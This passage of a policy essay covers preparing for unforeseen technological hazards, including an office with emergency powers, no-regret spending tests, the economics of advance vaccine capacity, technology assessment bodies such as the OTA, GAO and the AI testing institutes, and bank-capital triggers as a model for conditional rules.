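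The Congolese trial, called Tumaini, was prepared for products that its organisers had not yet chosen. It can include several vaccines under one set of arrangements, according to Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo*. Researchers began giving the Zaire vaccine to people who had been near patients while advisers were still deciding whether to recommend the two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo. Regulators could approve the outline of such a trial before an outbreak, leaving the names of the virus and the vaccine blank.

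### Three hazards and six preparations

Viruses are a favourable case because they come in families. Three hypothetical dangers with nothing in common can be used to test how far preparation extends. In the first, a small group engineers a pathogen. In the second, cheap autonomous weapons, such as swarms of tiny drones, spread among armies and criminals. In the third, thousands of factories adopt a new industrial material that turns out to be toxic. In Bostrom's scheme, the pathogen gives a small group the means of mass destruction, the weapons give states an incentive to strike first, and the material combines a hidden danger with a profit incentive for many firms to use it.

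| Preparation | Engineered pathogen | Cheap autonomous weapons | Toxic industrial material | Hazards served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent office that must investigate unfamiliar dangers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| A duty to report unexplained harm to that office | Yes, for hospitals and laboratories | Yes, for police and airports | Yes, for factories, doctors and water companies | 3 |
| A power to halt sales and use for a limited time | Yes, for equipment and services, though it can't recall a released germ | Yes, for civilian sales, though foreign armies would ignore it | Yes | 3 |
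| Stocks of masks and protective suits | Yes | Only if the weapons carry poison or germs | Yes, for workers and clean-up crews | 2 |
| Identity checks on buyers of key supplies | Yes, for made-to-order DNA | Hardly, since batteries and motors are on sale everywhere | No, since the buyers are ordinary firms | 1 |
| Prototype vaccines and ready-made trials | Yes | No | No | 1 |

Three of the six preparations serve all three hazards, and each of those three is an office, a duty or a power. The preparations that consist of equipment or science serve fewer hazards. This matches the order in which a legislature can settle the parts of a rule. It can settle the authority and the general response first because they depend least on the invention.

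The count measures how many hazards something covers, not how much good it does. In a pandemic, a vaccine that covers one hazard could save far more lives than an office that covers three. The office also scores well partly because the table doesn't describe its staff. A virologist has no special expertise in how drones pick targets, so a real office would have to employ or borrow several kinds of specialist, each adding to its cost.

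The weapons column is the weakest because even the preparations that apply there mostly cover civilians, while the worst users might be foreign governments. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that building and running a swarm of drones is currently much cheaper than defending against one. A government that cared most about autonomous weapons would focus on agreements with other states, but those agreements would do little about a toxic material at home.

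### Technologies that fit no category

People can already describe all three of these hazards. A critic could fairly object that any list drawn up today will miss the worst dangers because nobody has thought of them yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede much of this. They say that unimagined technologies might make up most of what is coming, and that even a person trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the next century's inventions and ideas.

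Bostrom's four kinds of vulnerability avoid part of the objection, because an invention can kill people through a hidden danger whether or not anyone predicted it. But categories broad enough to cover everything give little guidance about what to buy or whom to train. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour, and he recognises that people could not then choose to slow the dangerous ones. To allow for that choice, he has to suppose that the balls also differ in texture, which gives some clue to their colour. Real inventions usually give clues, because they grow out of earlier work, but nobody knows how often the clues will come early enough to act on.

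A government that does not know which technology is coming cannot control its ingredients, make vaccines or watch for a particular machine, but it can still watch for harm. A hospital can report a cluster of patients with an illness its doctors do not recognise, and a water company can report dead fish, even if neither knows the cause. The office that receives the reports can order tests and halt whatever product or activity the tests point to.

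This works only if the first harm is small enough to survive and appears soon enough to notice. A material that causes cancer after thirty years could be in every building before anyone reports a case. If the first use of a technology could kill huge numbers of people, the only protection is caution beforehand. Other fields could start strict, as the biologists at Asilomar did, and require stronger barriers when less is known. But somebody has to recognise that an experiment is unlike earlier ones.

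An invention can also have no clear regulator. The first draft of the EU's AI Act sorted systems mainly by their intended use, so it had no category suited to a general-purpose model. A living material that grows in a factory might fall under the regulator for biology, chemicals or workplace safety, and each could reasonably expect another to act. A legislature can prevent that now by naming one office that must take any case the others decline.

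## Preparations that help whichever hazard comes first

An office with emergency powers can stop sales and order tests, but it cannot hand out masks that nobody bought or vaccines that no factory can make. Governments also have to spend money before they know which hazard is coming. Supporters often call this spending "no-regret", a term they use for three kinds of measure that need separate arguments.

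Some measures are worth their cost even if no new hazard appears. Better ventilation in schools might be one, because children would catch fewer colds. Others, such as an up-to-date list of laboratories that could run emergency tests, bring little everyday benefit but cost very little. Hedges, such as a warehouse of antidotes to one nerve agent, are useful only if the hazard they guard against arrives, and they can be expensive.

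A measure is strictly no-regret only if it is worth taking even when no hazard occurs. A measure that helps only if a hazard occurs can still be the better choice, but its supporters have to argue about how likely that hazard is.

### A test and two worked examples

A simple sum shows whether a measure is worth buying. Planners start with its ordinary benefits, meaning everything it is worth if no new hazard comes. For each hazard, they then multiply the probability that it strikes by the loss it would cause and by the share of that loss the measure would prevent. The measure passes if all of this adds up to more than its cost:

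B + p₁s₁L₁ + p₂s₂L₂ + … > C

B is the measure's ordinary benefits and C is its cost. For each hazard, p is the probability, L is the loss, and s is the share of that loss the measure averts. The measure is strictly no-regret only if B alone exceeds C. In that case, it is worthwhile whatever the probabilities are, provided it makes no hazard worse.

Suppose a country is considering two measures for the next ten years. Its planners expect a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that would cost $100 billion, and a 1% chance of an engineered one that would cost $300 billion. These numbers are hypothetical.

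| | Better ventilation in schools and offices | Spare vaccine production lines |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Ordinary benefits | $2.5 billion, from less everyday illness | $0.6 billion, from renting the lines to makers of routine vaccines |
| Share of pandemic losses averted | 2% | 10% |
| Expected benefit, natural pandemic | $0.20 billion | $1.00 billion |
| Expected benefit, engineered pandemic | $0.06 billion | $0.30 billion |
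| Total benefits | $2.76 billion | $1.90 billion |
| Passes the test? | Yes | Yes |
| Strictly no-regret? | Yes | No |

Judged in advance, the production lines are the better purchase, with expected benefits of $1.90 for each dollar spent, compared with $1.38 for ventilation. If no hazard struck during the decade, however, the country would lose $400 million on the production lines and gain $500 million from the ventilation.

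The two measures are vulnerable to different mistakes. If the planners have overestimated both probabilities tenfold, the production lines' benefits fall to $0.73 billion and the lines fail the test, while ventilation still passes. But ventilation fails even with the original probabilities if it prevents only $1.5 billion of ordinary illness.

The test also treats each measure as if it acted alone. If clean air has already prevented half the infections in a pandemic, vaccines can prevent only the other half, so a government that buys both measures can't add the two results.

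### Six candidates

Wastewater monitoring can cover thousands of people with one sample from a sewage works, including those who never see a doctor, because people infected with many viruses shed them in their faeces. In 2022 British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered young children an extra vaccine dose, although doctors had found no case of paralysis. The United States has run a national monitoring system since 2020. These systems already help track familiar diseases, but most test for a fixed list of germs. To detect a new pathogen, laboratories have to sequence the genetic material in the sample and look for something unfamiliar, which costs more and produces more false leads.

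**Protective equipment and cleaner air.** Masks help even when people wear them badly. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Che and colleagues) cites a trial in Bangladesh in which free surgical masks cut the share of people with both Covid symptoms and antibodies by over 11%. Stockpiled masks expire, so somebody has to use and replace them. Air filters work before anyone has identified the germ. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air, and filters already in place would have helped throughout that delay. Filters remove particles, but it is less clear how much illness they prevent in occupied buildings, and whether they are strictly no-regret depends on that.

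Companies that make DNA to order can screen for misuse by comparing each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. A group of large suppliers has done this voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen, but a May 2025 executive order instructed officials to revise or replace those rules. Screening is fairly cheap, but it has almost no benefits apart from guarding against misuse. A determined buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, and software that looks for known sequences could miss a pathogen with an unfamiliar design.

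**Software hardening.** Criminals exploit the same software flaws that a hostile state or an AI system would, so fixing them is likely to be worth doing even if neither of those ever attacks. Getting people to install the fixes is often the hard part. Microsoft released a fix two months before the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which still disrupted hospitals in England. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI system hijacks it and causes a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it.

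**Emergency laboratories.** A laboratory that routinely tests for flu or food poisoning can switch to a new disease in an emergency if it has kept its trained staff. Laboratories that grow dangerous pathogens add a risk, because an accident could cause the kind of outbreak they are meant to fight. In the test, that risk would count as a negative share of losses averted. Routine testing rarely requires growing live virus, so a government can expand it without adding much of this risk.

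**Flexible vaccine manufacturing.** Glennerster, Che and colleagues argue that governments can secure spare capacity without building factories that stand idle. They can pay manufacturers a retainer to store equipment and add production lines quickly, or buy routine vaccines from several factories in turn so that each stays in practice. Regular use also exposes faults. During the Covid pandemic, the American company Emergent BioSolutions held reserve capacity but failed to supply Johnson & Johnson vaccines because of contamination.

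### What advance vaccine capacity would cost and save

The economic evidence for expanding vaccine manufacturing is unusually detailed. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) estimates what future pandemics will cost and how much the world would save by expanding vaccine production before the next one.

They estimated the relative sizes of epidemics from records going back to 1600, but used only the most recent 20 years to estimate how often epidemics occur, because medicine and the environment have changed. By their estimate, a pandemic at least as severe as Covid has about a 1% chance of starting in any year. They valued each life at $1.3 million and added lost economic output and lost schooling. The average loss is $712 billion a year, 73% of it from deaths.

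The programme modelled in the 2023 paper would let factories make an extra 24 billion courses of vaccine a year, enough for about three times the world's population. The capacity is this large because some of it would suit vaccines that fail, and because the aim is speed. The programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year to maintain. With further building during the pandemic, the world could vaccinate 70% of its people within six months. Glennerster, Che and colleagues later described the capacity as 24 billion doses, but the costs in the 2023 paper add up to $60 billion only if the unit is a full course.

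In the model's alternative, governments wait until the pandemic arrives to start building factories. They build before trials have finished, but shortages of materials and equipment limit them to 4.5 billion courses a year. The advance programme reaches the 70% target about seven months earlier. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan discounted future sums by 4% a year, so that later costs and benefits count for less. They found that the programme would cost $35 billion more than waiting and prevent an additional $539 billion of losses, for a net gain of $504 billion.

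This result assumes that vaccines can prevent only half the harm, because treatments and other measures deal with some of it and some people refuse vaccination. It also assumes an 80% chance that at least one type of vaccine works. When Glennerster and colleagues changed their assumptions one at a time, the gain never fell below $288 billion. The programme became worse than waiting only when they assumed pandemics were twenty times rarer. This is reassuring because other researchers think severe pandemics are more common than the paper assumes. Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite one forecast of three pandemics per century at least as severe as Covid.

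Historical records contain no pandemic engineered to be worse than natural ones. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan also capped the death rate at the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu, about 18 deaths a year per thousand people. Without the cap, the net gain rises to $1,255 billion. A government worried about engineered pathogens could therefore treat the main result as a conservative estimate, provided a vaccine would work against those pathogens.

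The assumption about rent is more doubtful. In the model, owners recover 70% of the cost of the spare capacity by renting it out between pandemics. But 24 billion two-dose courses would be about six doses a year for everyone alive, and it is hard to see who would rent that much. By the paper's cost formula, losing all the rent would add roughly $100 billion to the cost and leave a gain of about $400 billion. The programme passes the test by a wide margin, but it is not strictly no-regret, because even with the rent the world would lose money on it if no pandemic came.

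Countries could also gain by acting alone. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that national versions of the programme would yield a net gain of $61 billion for the United States and $15 billion for Brazil.

### Resilience when nobody knows the odds

Pandemics have left four centuries of records, far more than exist for most hazards that AI-accelerated science might produce. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe also lack a record of similar events, and have no precise model either, so their estimates are personal guesses that can differ by orders of magnitude. Using these guesses in a cost-benefit calculation does not make them more reliable.

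Narayanan and Kapoor would make resilience the main policy, by which they mean acting before harm occurs so that a society can limit the damage when it does. They prefer policies that are useful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Examples include early warning systems, technical experts in government, legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report harmful incidents. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as possible catastrophes.

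Their objection to probabilities seems just as strong for an engineered pathogen, which has no track record either. It does not affect strictly no-regret measures, which can be justified without any probabilities. For a hedge, planners can calculate how likely the hazard would have to be for the purchase to break even. In the worked example, the production lines break even if both pandemics are about a third as likely as the planners thought. Officials may agree that the true odds are above the break-even level even if they cannot agree on a number.

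Resilience is less suitable as the main policy for hazards that might do irreparable damage the first time they occur. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the most extreme AI scenarios as speculative, so they have less reason to plan for such hazards. Someone who expects engineered pandemics would put more weight on prevention, including DNA screening.

### Speeding up defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants people to build protective technology faster than dangerous technology. He first argued for this in a 2023 essay. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Defensive Accelerationism*, that essay covered cybersecurity, biosecurity, physical infrastructure and the way people get information. He calls the idea d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

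Buterin argues that where attack is easier than defence, people live with the constant risk of catastrophe or submit to a ruler who promises protection. He accepts that slowing technology down has worked in places, as with limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, but thinks it has serious drawbacks and cannot work forever, because whoever cheats gets ahead. He illustrates the alternative, better defences, with a story set in 2042. A virus five times worse than Covid fades within two months because buildings filter their air and pocket testers warn people when to put on a mask. The story shows how the measures might reinforce one another, but it is fiction and assumes that 60% of people follow the advice.

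Buterin's 2025 essay also gives a reason to expect such measures to have ordinary benefits. He thinks the tools people need to survive are closely related to those that help them thrive. Solar panels and batteries, for example, supply cheap clean power and keep a town running when the grid fails. This helps show where to look for no-regret measures, but he picked examples that fit, and some protections, such as a stockpile of nerve-agent antidotes, have little everyday use.

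Critics concerned with AI safety object that there may not be time. If AI systems match humans in three years and far surpass them in another three, nobody will have finished installing the filters. Buterin calls this the most compelling argument against his first essay. He replies that we should consider liability rules and, if those are too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He therefore doesn't expect defensive technology to be enough if AI advances that quickly. The objection is also a reason to start building early, especially as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that the challenges will come in rapid succession.

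### What else the money could buy

Money spent on vaccine factories can't pay for teachers or malaria treatment. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan accounted for this by assuming that each dollar of public spending costs society more than a dollar. Setting that cost at $1.30 barely changed the result. The advance programme became worse than waiting only when the cost exceeded $15.

That is a strong answer to the claim that waiting would be cheaper, but it doesn't show that vaccine capacity is the best use of the money, because the comparison leaves out clean air, wastewater monitoring and ordinary health care. Counting only the lives saved, Glennerster, Che and colleagues estimate that the capacity costs $4,000 for each year of life, which they consider highly cost-effective. Basic health programmes in poor countries can often save a year of life for much less, so a health ministry with a small,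 fixed budget could reasonably fund those first and leave the vaccine factories to richer governments.

### When every policy is "no-regret"

Advocates can call almost any policy they already wanted "no regret". Narayanan and Kapoor sort proposals for resilience into four groups and apply the label to the first three, which include early warning systems, protecting the free press, fairer labour markets and greater international cooperation. Many people would support all of these, but the essay gives no costs, and policies that help in every future can still cost more than they are worth. Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly don't apply the label to the fourth group, which includes releasing AI models openly. Those policies would help if AI develops like other technologies but might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

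Requiring anyone who calls a measure no-regret to put figures on its ordinary benefits and its cost makes the claim easier to check. The comparison should also include burdens that don't appear in a budget, such as lost privacy. Wastewater samples from a single building could reveal things about its residents, and DNA suppliers that screen customers have to collect information about them.

### When the money stops

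Even a good preparation fails if a government stops funding it before the hazard arrives. On 5 August 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2025) announced that it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which funds medical defences against pandemics and attacks. An mRNA vaccine gives the body instructions for making a piece of a virus, and factories may be able to switch to a new disease largely by changing those instructions.

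The decision covered 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) lists terminated contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, reduced contracts with other firms, and proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur that were not yet under contract. ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025) reports that some final-stage contracts could finish but that HHS would start no new mRNA projects. BioPharm International's *Reaction and Fallout as HHS ‘Winds Down’ mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025) reports that the decision did not affect other uses of mRNA within the department. The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts* notes that the department had already cancelled Moderna's bird flu vaccine contract in May.

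HHS said that mRNA vaccines are ineffective against respiratory infections such as Covid and flu. Rosen reports in *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* that scientists call HHS's safety and efficacy concerns factually wrong. The evidence on deaths favours the scientists. Glennerster, Che and colleagues concede that Covid vaccines did not stop transmission for as long as health officials had hoped, but cite an estimate that all types of Covid vaccine, including mRNA, together prevented over 14 million deaths in their first year. The vaccine scientist Peter Hotez warned that the federal government may no longer be a reliable driver of medical innovation, according to AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes 500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development*.

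The cancellations were more deliberate than the usual loss of interest after a crisis. According to Nordic Life Science's *USA*, HHS said it had reviewed investments made during the Covid pandemic and decided against the technology. Earlier, in 2023, Glennerster and colleagues had warned that owners were already converting mRNA factories to other uses as demand for Covid vaccines fell. Their model assumes that capacity wears out by 8% a year unless somebody replaces it. At that rate, a programme that a government paid for once and then ignored would have about 43% of its capacity left after ten years.

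Routine use helps pay for spare capacity between emergencies. Glennerster, Che and colleagues suggest subsidising mRNA flu vaccines so that manufacturers move away from growing the vaccine in eggs, which is hard to expand quickly. But a government that distrusts mRNA will not pay that subsidy, so it is safer to spread the money over several technologies and countries. In 2022 Germany contracted with five manufacturers to keep production ready for more than one type of vaccine, which leaves it less exposed if a later government loses faith in one type.

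## Building a body that can assess new technology early

The US health department and its critics disagreed about what the evidence on mRNA vaccines showed, and the department had the power to act on its own reading. Conditional rules face a similar difficulty. To apply the hypothetical law on desktop DNA printers, for instance, somebody has to test a printer and interpret the result, and the companies, courts and legislators who must act on the finding have to believe it. Governments should build the capacity for such assessments before they choose triggers, because they can't act on a trigger unless someone can tell whether it has been met. An office created in the middle of a dispute will also look partisan from the start.

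An assessment body has four jobs: scanning for new techniques, testing what they can do, advising lawmakers on their options, and warning them when a danger is close. Testing requires equipment and access to the product. A balanced report for lawmakers can take months, while a warning may have to go out within days on incomplete evidence. Scanning has become more urgent. Regulators used to assume they could ignore new developments until they reached a certain scale, but small firms can now grow large very fast, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Anticipatory regulation* (2017). Ojanen and colleagues describe governments' use of foresight in technology policy as still piecemeal.

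The legislature also has to decide who appoints the body's leaders, who may order a study, whether the body can demand secret or commercial information, what protects its budget, and whether lawmakers must respond to its findings.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to provide "early indications" of the likely benefits and harms of new technology. Members had complained for a decade that they depended on the executive branch for technical facts. In 1963, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees often took advice on a programme from the scientists who had conceived it and would spend its money.

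A board of twelve members of Congress, six from each chamber and six from each party, governed the office. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss him early. Committee chairs and the board could request studies, as could the director after consulting the board. Federal agencies had to give the office the information it requested, and the board could issue subpoenas. The law barred the office from running laboratories, so it could weigh other people's evidence but not do its own tests.

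A full study usually took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000, not counting overheads, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*, the archive it compiled as it closed. Staff first discussed the subject with the committee and wrote a proposal for the board to accept or reject. They then recruited an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome, hired contractors and held workshops. The panel criticised the work but did not have to agree. Peter Blair, an assistant director, said that if a consensus had been possible, Congress probably wouldn't have asked for the study. As many as a hundred outsiders reviewed the draft. Before release, the board checked that staff had followed the process and considered all sides. The final report set out options and their consequences but seldom recommended one.

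This process let politicians approve a study without endorsing its contents. One board member voted to release a report on the textile industry, then issued a press release the next day criticising some of its options.

The office's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or $33.4 million in 2019 prices. About 200 people worked there in its later years, and it published around 750 reports and papers. Early on, Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a study because drug manufacturers and government experts had given his subcommittee contradictory testimony about generic drugs. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman who served on the board, credited a study of climate change with helping Congress evaluate more than 131 bills. He said this in a farewell tribute, so it is weak evidence of the study's effect.

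In 1975, 14 years before the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, the office published a report on tanker safety and oil spills. It reissued the report in 1990, after the spill. But a report cannot make lawmakers act. Under the 1972 Act, Congress was to use the office's information "whenever appropriate" and did not have to reply. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 is stricter, requiring ministers to answer their advisory committee's yearly progress report by a fixed date. A legislature could likewise commit itself to debating a warning within sixty days, without promising to agree with it.

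### From early warning to advice on request

Some of the OTA's founders wanted it to monitor technology broadly and raise concerns without being asked. The historian Gregory Kunkle argues in a 1995 article that Congress had it advise on request instead, because members mainly wanted a source of facts independent of the president. Committee chairs and the board chose the topics, and outside experts commented afterwards. The second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities in the late 1970s and lasted barely a year. His successor, John Gibbons, surveyed committees every year about their needs and stayed until 1993.

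In 1984 the office published a study critical of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of political bias and of disclosing sensitive information. Three analysts whom Gibbons chose to review the study commended it, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. According to Kunkle, the disclosure charge did not hold up, but the office largely avoided contentious subjects afterwards.

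Kunkle thought this caution earned the office a reputation for neutrality but made its work resemble that of the Congressional Research Service, which also answers members' questions, so critics could ask why Congress needed both. A body whose findings trigger a law would have to be less cautious. Listing options works well for advice, but this body would have to state whether a machine or a pathogen had crossed a threshold, and people with money at stake would often dispute the finding.

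### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections after promising smaller government, and the new Congress stopped funding the office. It closed on 29 September 1995. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of its budget, acknowledged that it had done a good job but said other agencies could do the same work. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, later complained that its reports too often arrived after Congress had made its decisions. Some Republicans also believed that the office gave liberal policies the appearance of scientific support. A proposal to keep about 140 of its 190 staff inside the Congressional Research Service failed.

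The claim of duplication looks weak in hindsight. Congress turned to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, but its use of them soon fell back to the earlier level, according to one analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service. No other congressional agency began making technology assessments until 2002. The complaint about speed is stronger, and faster research would make it more serious.

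The evenly divided board helped the office appear fair, but it could not protect the budget from a majority that wanted to cut spending. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could revive the office by funding it again. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final law left the money out.

### The American successor and a European survivor

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has gradually taken over much of the work. It began in 2002 with a pilot study of biometric checks at borders. In 2019 it created a dedicated science and technology team of 49 people, which it expected to reach 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). By February 2025 the team had published 32 assessments. It also writes two-page briefings in about three months and answers some questions from members within a day. A 2023 briefing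 on drone swarms found that most uses were still fairly simple.

The team often starts studies on its own initiative, and Peterson lost his support at the OTA over the same freedom. GAO's head also serves a single 15-year term, which partly protects the agency from elections. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Orice Williams Brown (2026), GAO's acting head, lists assessments since 2019, finished or under way, on AI in drug development, pandemic origins and the tracing of chemical weapons to their makers. Brown told senators that the team had also begun publishing papers on emerging trends, including gene editing and general-purpose robots.

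Funding remains a concern. CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, which argues for reviving the OTA, warned that GAO's technology assessments could disappear. Congress instead kept GAO's main funding flat at about $812 million, but costs have risen. Even the increase Brown requested would leave GAO as a whole with about 10% fewer staff in 2027 than at the end of fiscal year 2024.

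Congress may also have too few staff to read the reports. The National Academy of Public Administration, which reviewed scientific advice to Congress in 2019, found that the number of committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. It recommended a congressional science adviser who would help committees recruit people with technical knowledge. GAO later said it had substantially closed the gaps in support that the academy had identified. That is GAO's judgement of its own services, and it is better evidence of what support Congress can get than of what members use.

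Several European parliaments copied the OTA. Germany's Bundestag set up its version in 1990 and still has it. A parliamentary committee supervises the office, and members from the different party groups choose the studies together. A research institute in Karlsruhe employs the staff and runs the office under a renewable contract, which keeps the staff at some distance from politicians. They have studied synthetic biology and autonomous weapons. The office may have survived partly because German parties usually govern in coalitions, so one party can seldom abolish an institution alone. Such offices have been less secure elsewhere in Europe. Denmark's board of technology lost its public funding and became a private foundation in 2012.

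### The bodies that test AI

The testing bodies that governments have founded since 2023 test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of a government department. Its researchers examine advanced models, sometimes before release, to see whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. It also had "safety" in its name until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it after a change of president and gave it more responsibility for helping industry and for national security.

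Neither institute started with a legal right to inspect a company's models. Each relies on agreements with developers, who could cooperate less after an unwelcome finding. Models that anyone can download are easier to test, and the American centre published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. Bommasani and colleagues found AI companies opaque in key areas. They recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, which would make independent testing safer for evaluators, though a company could still refuse to give them special access. The Innovation Growth Lab article suggests greater transparency to help keep regulators from falling under the influence of the firms they work with. For a testing body, that could mean publishing what access each company gave and withheld.

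The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members review existing research and write a yearly summary, but they do not test models. The panel's mandate excludes military uses, including autonomous weapons.

| Body | Who oversees it | Does it run tests? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 | Twelve legislators, half from each party | No | Any technology |
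| German parliamentary office | A parliamentary committee | No | Any technology |
| GAO's science team | The head of GAO, who reports to Congress | Rarely; it mainly reviews evidence | Any technology |
| UK AI Security Institute | A government department | Yes | AI models |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Commerce Department | Yes | AI models |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly | No | AI outside the military |

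### Who watches biology, chemistry and materials

None of the surviving bodies in the table has a standing duty to track what AI is doing to biology, chemistry or materials science. The AI institutes come closest when they test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. These tests can show that a model is dangerous, but not that a laboratory has already used one to design a new toxin, or that factories are adopting a material nobody has studied. GAO and the German office could investigate either case, but only if somebody chose the topic.

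Some specialist bodies already do part of this work. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has a scientific advisory board that reports on advances in chemistry. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had failed to agree on an equivalent by the end of 2025. Regulators such as the US Environmental Protection Agency review new industrial chemicals, but only after companies submit them. If AI greatly increased the number of new chemicals, the agency might first notice through a growing backlog.

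A legislature could also require an existing general office to report regularly on fields where AI is speeding up dangerous work, and to keep contracts with laboratories that can check a claimed result within weeks. This need not cost much. The OTA's last full budget, in 2019 prices, was less than a thousandth of the $60 billion that Glennerster, Snyder and Tan estimated for building spare vaccine capacity.

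Claims about dangerous technology are harder to check than most others. The obvious way to confirm a design for a more contagious virus is to make the virus, which would create the hazard. Assessors would often have to judge from partial evidence, such as computer models or experiments on harmless fragments, and accept more uncertainty than they would about a battery or a drug. They also could not always publish their reasons, because a detailed warning might serve as instructions. The OTA published most of its work, so outsiders could check it for bias. A body that must keep some findings secret needs another check, such as a small group of legislators from several parties with clearance to read the full evidence.

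## Choosing the indicators that switch a rule on

An assessment body can test a new machine or pathogen, but somebody has to decide beforehand which result should bring a rule into force. The drafters of a conditional rule choose an indicator, who measures it, the level that triggers the rule, and who declares that the indicator has reached that level. They also decide whether the rule then takes effect automatically and what switches it off.

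In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) would reserve triggers for hazards whose remedies are expensive or need long preparation, because a government can adopt a cheap remedy now. He also looks for a plausible account of how the harm would happen, and for very high stakes, such as a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage.

### Bank capital, an indicator that moves late

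American banking law has used triggers since 1991, when Congress required regulators to take "prompt corrective action" as a bank's capital falls. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The law sorts banks into five categories, mainly by the ratio of capital to assets. One version of the ratio weights assets by risk, so a risky loan counts more than a government bond.

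| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital as a share of total assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | A recovery plan, normally within 45 days, and limits on growth |
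| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Stronger measures, such as a forced sale of shares or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Normally a receiver or conservator within 90 days |

Congress wanted to limit bank regulators' freedom to be lenient. In 1991 the GAO found that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of the 72 cases it sampled. It also found that capital was typically a lagging indicator, which falls only after other things have gone wrong. GAO's *Bank Supervision* proposed a "tripwire system" tied to specific unsafe practices. Congress told regulators to set standards for sound management, but it tied the compulsory steps to capital.

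More than 300 insured banks and savings institutions failed in the financial crisis that began in 2007, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). American Banker's *GAO* reported that the corrective steps triggered by low capital had done little since 2008 to reduce the fund's losses on banks that eventually failed. *Bank Regulation* explained that trouble with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually appears before its capital falls, and by then it may be too late to save the bank.

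A 2007 GAO review found that regulators generally applied the rule properly and had often responded to a bank's problems before its capital fell. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review involving the central bank's inspector general, also found that regulators had applied the rule appropriately. It attributed the rule's limited effect to the reliance on capital and the sudden economic decline.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without setting off the capital trigger. At the end of 2022 its capital was about 16% of risk-weighted assets, above the 10% line. Rising interest rates had cut the market value of bonds it meant to hold to maturity by about $15 billion, nearly as much as its shareholders' stake, but the rules let it leave that loss out of its capital. On 8 March the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on other bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and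 regulators closed the bank the day after that. Even if the trigger had gone off on 8 March, the legal deadlines of 45 and 90 days would have been too long.

Capital has the advantage that a bank cannot easily dispute a number from its own accounts. A judgement about the bank's managers comes earlier but is easier to dispute. Another GAO review found that regulators had often spotted weak management early in past crises but did not always get banks to fix it. A law can use both kinds of indicator, so that a poor judgement of management leads to an inspection and low capital leads to closure.

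### How sure officials should be

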